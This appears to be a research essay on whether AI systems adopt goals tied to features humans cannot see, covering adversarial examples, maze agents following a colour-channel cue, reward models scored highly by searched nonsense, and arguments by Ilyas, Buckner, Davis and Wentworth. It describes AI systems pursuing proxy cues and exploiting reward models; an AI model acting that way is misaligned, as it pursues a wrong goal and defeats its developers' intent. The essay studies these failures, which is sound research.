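The evidence that ordinary data contain predictive features humans cannot see is strong. Networks trained only on pictures that looked mislabelled could classify ordinary photographs, and other networks recognised patients' race in X-rays so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell what the images were.

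There is also good evidence that networks use unseen features under standard training, but it is less clear how heavily they rely on them. Networks followed planted cues almost completely, but those cues were perfect predictors, and a pretrained network followed one of them only partly. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, a standard network beat an adversarially trained one by only about six percentage points.

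If a learner can represent an unseen feature that fits the training data, then the criteria consistent with that data include some that nobody would list. This counting argument does not show that training will select any of them.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that these criteria will persist after designers add data. The closest evidence for this comes from maze agents that recognised their target by one colour channel, a cue that a designer varying "colour" and "shape" might have missed. But researchers exposed that cue with red, green and blue lines, which anyone could have added to the training mazes. None of the experiments showed an unseen cue still directing a capable system's actions after training on the varied data that a careful designer would collect.

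### Fresh data can break a cue by accident

A designer can break the link between a cue and the label without knowing that the cue exists. Photographs from another country, camera or season differ from the old ones in many ways that nobody planned. If the cue gives the wrong answer on a fraction q of new pictures, the chance that n new pictures include no such case is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 500, that chance is about 0.7%. The new data would almost certainly contain evidence against the cue.

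That evidence may be too weak to change what the system learns, because training only slightly penalizes a rule that is wrong on 1% of examples. A few revealing levels prevented most failures in CoinRun, but under the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a proxy can survive when such cases are rare enough.

Cues also stop being predictive on new data only if they depend on where the original data came from. A mark left by one hospital's scanner stops predicting disease at another hospital, but the fine texture of fur is associated with cats everywhere. The faint patterns in CIFAR-10 still helped networks classify newly collected photographs.

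A cue that accompanies cats everywhere is mostly harmless in a classifier that receives only natural photographs, but a system that acts can produce the cue without the cat. Zack Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) argues that, for AI systems that choose actions, a function that is right on almost every natural input is still unsafe as a guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones. Fresh data therefore work well against cues that come from one source, but poorly against cues that hold in all natural data and fail under optimisation.

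### When the cue is only part of what the system learns

Unseen cues rarely predict the label perfectly, so a network usually combines them with visible features. One might expect a goal that is nine-tenths correct to produce behaviour roughly nine-tenths correct.

Whether it does depends on how easily the system can change each part. Suppose a system maximises 0.9·v + 0.1·c, where v is what the designers want and c is an unseen cue. One unit of effort raises v by 0.1 or c by 2. Effort spent on v then adds 0.09 to the total, and effort spent on c adds 0.2, so the system puts everything into the cue. In general, it prefers the cue when

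w_c · k_c > w_v · k_v

where w is the weight on each part and k is how far one unit of effort moves it.

If the cue cannot rise above 1, however, it can add at most 0.1, and once the system has collected that, it turns to what the designers want. The objection therefore holds for cues with a low maximum, but not for cues like the spinning speed of the Reacher arm, which could go far beyond anything in the training clips.

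Springer and colleagues found that many non-robust features may be pieces of patterns people recognise, which is another reason to expect partial success. A network that responds to a dog's nose is at least responding to dogs, but a system rewarded for triggering that response could do so with noses alone.

### A failure of skill, a bad loss or a wrong goal

When GoogLeNet classifies a panda as a gibbon, it may simply lack skill, or its designers may have chosen the wrong loss. The loss rewarded accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a network that uses faint patterns to achieve it meets that objective. On either view, the example shows nothing about goals.

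The choice between these descriptions affects what to expect from more capable models. They should make fewer such errors if the problem is a lack of skill, but may exploit the loss more thoroughly if it rewards the wrong thing. The descriptions also overlap, because one can describe almost any clumsy behaviour as the skilful pursuit of some odd goal.

The objection is right about classifiers, and the altered panda is not an example of a misaligned goal. It does not apply to the maze agents, which kept their skill but headed for the wrong object. It also leaves out reward models. These only score behaviour, but if their criterion is wrong, a system that developers train to maximise the scores can learn the wrong goal.

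### Is this just ordinary superficial correlation?

In a comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argue that the work of Ilyas and colleagues illustrates a principle researchers already accepted, that models pick up superficial patterns that predict the label in one set of data, then fail when those patterns change. Adversarial examples are the worst case of such a change. Other researchers had shown that a network can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail, in pictures that look plain grey to people.

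Hendrycks and Gilmer therefore want researchers to stop concentrating on tiny pixel changes chosen to fool a network. Adversarial training against such changes can make a network less accurate in other conditions. In one test, it cut accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. They think this training makes the network rely on a different set of superficial patterns.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that networks need to withstand many more kinds of change, but reply that most researchers had treated this brittleness as a flaw that better models would remove, not as a result of using informative features. They add that finding other kinds of features that are useful but that humans can't understand would strengthen their case.

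The two sides largely agree about the mechanism but do not fully address its consequences for a designer. A designer who learns that a network uses green backgrounds to recognise frogs can break the correlation by photographing frogs on sand. To do the same for a faint pattern, the designer first needs a tool that reveals it. Unseen cues are thus a special case of superficial correlation in which the usual remedy needs an extra and sometimes difficult step.

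### Explanations people can understand

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a network relies on features people do not perceive, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, because the explanation must either include those features or omit them. They criticise methods that tidy up explanations to make them look sensible, because these methods hide features the network uses. In their view, developers who want understandable networks have to build human preferences about features into training.

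A simple explanation of a classifier's behavior can be misleading. The first section described a classifier that puts weight 0.6 on a cat's shape and 0.4 on a faint pattern. The explanation that it answers yes when a picture contains a cat's shape correctly predicts its answer for all four normal combinations of the two features, and fails only when something pushes the pattern far outside its normal range. A designer could check this explanation against thousands of ordinary pictures without finding an error.

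Some interpretability researchers argue that if image networks depend on features people cannot grasp intuitively, people may never fully understand these networks by inspecting them. They conclude that it would then be better to train networks that are easier to understand from the start.

That conclusion is plausible for unaided intuition, but people can often understand a feature they cannot perceive. Chu and colleagues made CycleGAN's hidden signal visible by increasing the contrast, and displaying each colour channel separately would expose the maze agents' cue. Hu and colleagues recovered a teacher model's favourite animal from numbers that meant nothing to a reader. A feature made of thousands of weak patterns, like those Goh constructed, would be harder to describe, although a short formula might still capture it. The limit that Ilyas and colleagues identify therefore holds firmly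 for explanations in terms of what people see, but less so when explanations can use instruments and mathematics.

### Real patterns or artefacts?

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before neural networks. Suppose "grue" means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Nelson Goodman used this example to ask why people expect only the green rule to hold in future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice properties that were useful to track.

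Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that Quine's answer gives a reason to trust the features people notice but no reason to distrust the rest. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. A network might likewise detect real patterns that people miss, and fields such as protein folding might advance by using them.

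A pattern can be predictive without being a property of the thing observed. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts, because the instrument helps create them. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, although there was no flare in the scene. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots near the jump, no matter how many waves they add. The overshoot shows where the jump is but makes it look too high.

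Buckner suggests three ways to distinguish artefacts from real patterns. Researchers can find out which design choices produce a pattern, check whether very different methods detect it, and change it to see whether the thing it predicts changes too.

Buckner's experience illustrates the last test. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one German forest reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape in the field of vision. The aura perfectly predicted that Buckner was in that forest on a sunny day, but treating it with medicine would not have affected the trees. By contrast, if biologists could alter a pattern that a network had found in a protein and get the fold the network predicted, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was real.

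Networks of several designs learn the faint patterns in photographs, but Li and colleagues found that these patterns are much less useful to networks trained without labels. This suggests that the patterns depend on the training method as well as on the photographs. Agreement between similar networks is weaker evidence, because Stevinson and colleagues showed that networks can share a vulnerability without sharing a predictive feature.

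Buckner is concerned with scientific prediction, but the distinction matters even more for goals, because an artefact can be a good predictor and still be a terrible goal. A person can safely rely on the aura to tell whether they are in the forest. But if they want to be in the forest, they should not pursue the aura, because they could produce it elsewhere with a flashing lamp.

### Can training iron out the squiggles?

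Davis asks whether adversarial examples show that gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, is "too smart" or "too dumb". It could be too smart because it finds useful patterns that people miss and its designers did not ask for, or too dumb because it fails to find the right rule.

The essay's example of such a failure is an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones, yet most of its decision boundary was in the wrong place.

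A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 500 dimensions, and a classifier calls a point "inner" when

α₁·x₁² + α₂·x₂² + … + α₅₀₀·x₅₀₀² < 1

To be right everywhere, the classifier needs every α to lie between about 0.59 and 1. Suppose instead that half are 0.3 and half are 1.3, so that all of them fall outside this range. At a random point the errors nearly cancel. The sum is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the classifier mislabels fewer than one random point in a billion. But an inner point that lies along an axis with α = 1.3 scores 1.3, so the classifier labels it "outer". Random testing would almost never find that point, but an attacker using gradients would find it quickly.

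This classifier uses no hidden feature of the data, since a person who measured the distances would soon notice that they are all exactly 1 or 1.3. The example shows that a system can fail badly under search even when no unseen criterion is involved. This is a good reason not to treat every adversarial example as a sign of such a criterion, and Nakkiran's attacks that fool only one network are another. *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* describes the same pattern and compares it with AI alignment as a whole, because errors can be extremely numerous and still be almost impossible to find by chance.

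According to Davis, alignment researchers disagree on this question. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles", special inputs on which they go wrong, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network than classifying most pictures correctly, and that adversarial training would therefore probably work with enough capacity and data.

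Davis leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues in which images altered to fool robust networks also fooled people. The changes measured up to 30 in L2 distance, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on them. The attacks exploited weaknesses that the networks shared with human vision.

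In a comment on the essay, one reader identifies the main difficulty in extending this result to goals. Adversarial training needs a list of allowed changes and a correct answer for each changed input. With photographs, developers can assume that a tiny change to the pixels doesn't change the label. Nobody has a similar rule for plans that could change the world in arbitrary ways. Asking people to judge each plan would be slow, and people have blind spots too.

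Results on photographs also suggest that the remedy would require a lot of computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people on CIFAR-10 would take an impractical amount, and their estimate covers only one simple kind of change to very small pictures. Their results support Christiano's view that more capacity helps, but they do not show that enough capacity would be practical.

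### Will capable learners share our concepts?

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a reason to expect capable systems to use concepts much like ours. Most details of a tree, such as the positions of its molecules, have no noticeable effect on anything far away, but a few broad facts about it do. A system that has to predict a lot with limited memory will therefore keep the broad facts and discard the rest. Wentworth calls the resulting concepts natural abstractions and expects many different learners to arrive at the same ones.

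The essay's reasoning suggests how to interpret adversarial examples, though the essay does not discuss them. The faint pattern in a cat's fur helps to label the photograph, but it helps little in predicting what the cat will do next or how it will sound. A network that only sorts small still pictures into ten classes does not have to predict either. The concept of a cat would be more useful to a network that also had to predict videos, sounds and text. This account fits Li and colleagues' finding that visible features carry over between training methods much better than faint ones.

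A system can learn a concept of human values without adopting them as its goal. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will contain a simple representation of human values and, if they do, only a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback will make a system pursue those values. Wentworth puts the overall chance of getting such a system at about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run.

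Feedback only approximates what people want. Suppose a rule that follows people's real values predicts 90% of raters' choices, and a rule that also models the raters' unnoticed biases predicts 92%. The two rules disagree on 6% of choices, and the biased rule is right on two-thirds of those. After 100 choices, the biased rule leads by an average of 2 correct predictions, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the data hardly distinguish the two rules. After 10,000 choices, it leads by an average of 200, with a standard deviation of about 24. Wentworth's hopeful scenario needs data good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the biases, and Wentworth acknowledges that there may be no such middle range.

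Unseen features can therefore still shape a system's goals through human feedback, even if the system understands people well. It may learn exactly which cues sway raters without their noticing, and follow those cues.

*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a more basic objection, that the concepts a system forms depend on its sensors. A system with a black-and-white camera has no use for the concept of red. The maze agents illustrate this, because brightness in the green channel was a simple property of their input and "yellow" was not. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that larger systems receive much richer data, where such differences matter less. That reply is reasonable for models that learn from human text and video, but weaker for systems that work with data people never perceive directly.

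### What each position predicts as models improve

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) pointed out that game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were superhuman on average and still highly vulnerable to attack. This challenged an assumption many safety researchers had held for years, that more capable systems would also be harder to fool.

| Position | What to expect from more capable models | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
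|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | They keep using unseen features unless training discourages it | Leading chatbots described an altered panda as a dog, and networks learned from medical images that looked mislabelled |
| Hendrycks and Gilmer | Protection against one kind of change does not guarantee protection against others | Adversarial training helped greatly with corrupted tissue slides but was not the best method for pneumonia X-rays |
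| Christiano and Davis | With enough capacity and better training, their errors come to resemble ours | The best robust CIFAR-10 network scores 75% under attack, and the leaderboard lists no model newer than 2024 |
| Yudkowsky | A powerful search still finds inputs on which they go wrong | A search found nonsense that a leading reward model scored far above good answers |
| Wentworth | They represent human concepts well but may not pursue them | Larger language models trained with different seeds grew more alike, while reward models trained on the same preferences kept different values |

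Buckner's view implies that better models will find more patterns people cannot see, and that researchers will have to investigate each kind to learn whether it is an artefact. The view does not lead to a single forecast about scale.

Several results fit more than one position. The chatbots' mistake could come from a faint but useful pattern or from a flaw, and nobody has retrained a network on such pictures to find out which. The same doubt applies to the nonsense text. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect fading interest in a small dataset.

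The evidence about human preferences is more reassuring. Movva and colleagues found that features people can describe account for most of what predicts raters' choices. If that holds for the data developers use to train leading models, unseen cues can have less influence on those models' goals. The comparison of reward models built on Gemma and Llama suggests that a model's earlier training may be a greater source of unintended values than unseen cues, and that these values can be easy to see once someone looks for them.

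A direct test would start with a capable pretrained agent and a cue that people cannot perceive. Researchers would train the agent with the cue predicting reward about as well as natural cues do, and add the variety to the training data that a careful designer unaware of the cue would choose. They would then have the agent choose between the cue and the intended goal. If agents trained this way consistently chose the intended goal, the claim that designers' added data leave unseen criteria in place would be much weaker. If even a few in a hundred chose the cue, ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal which ones.
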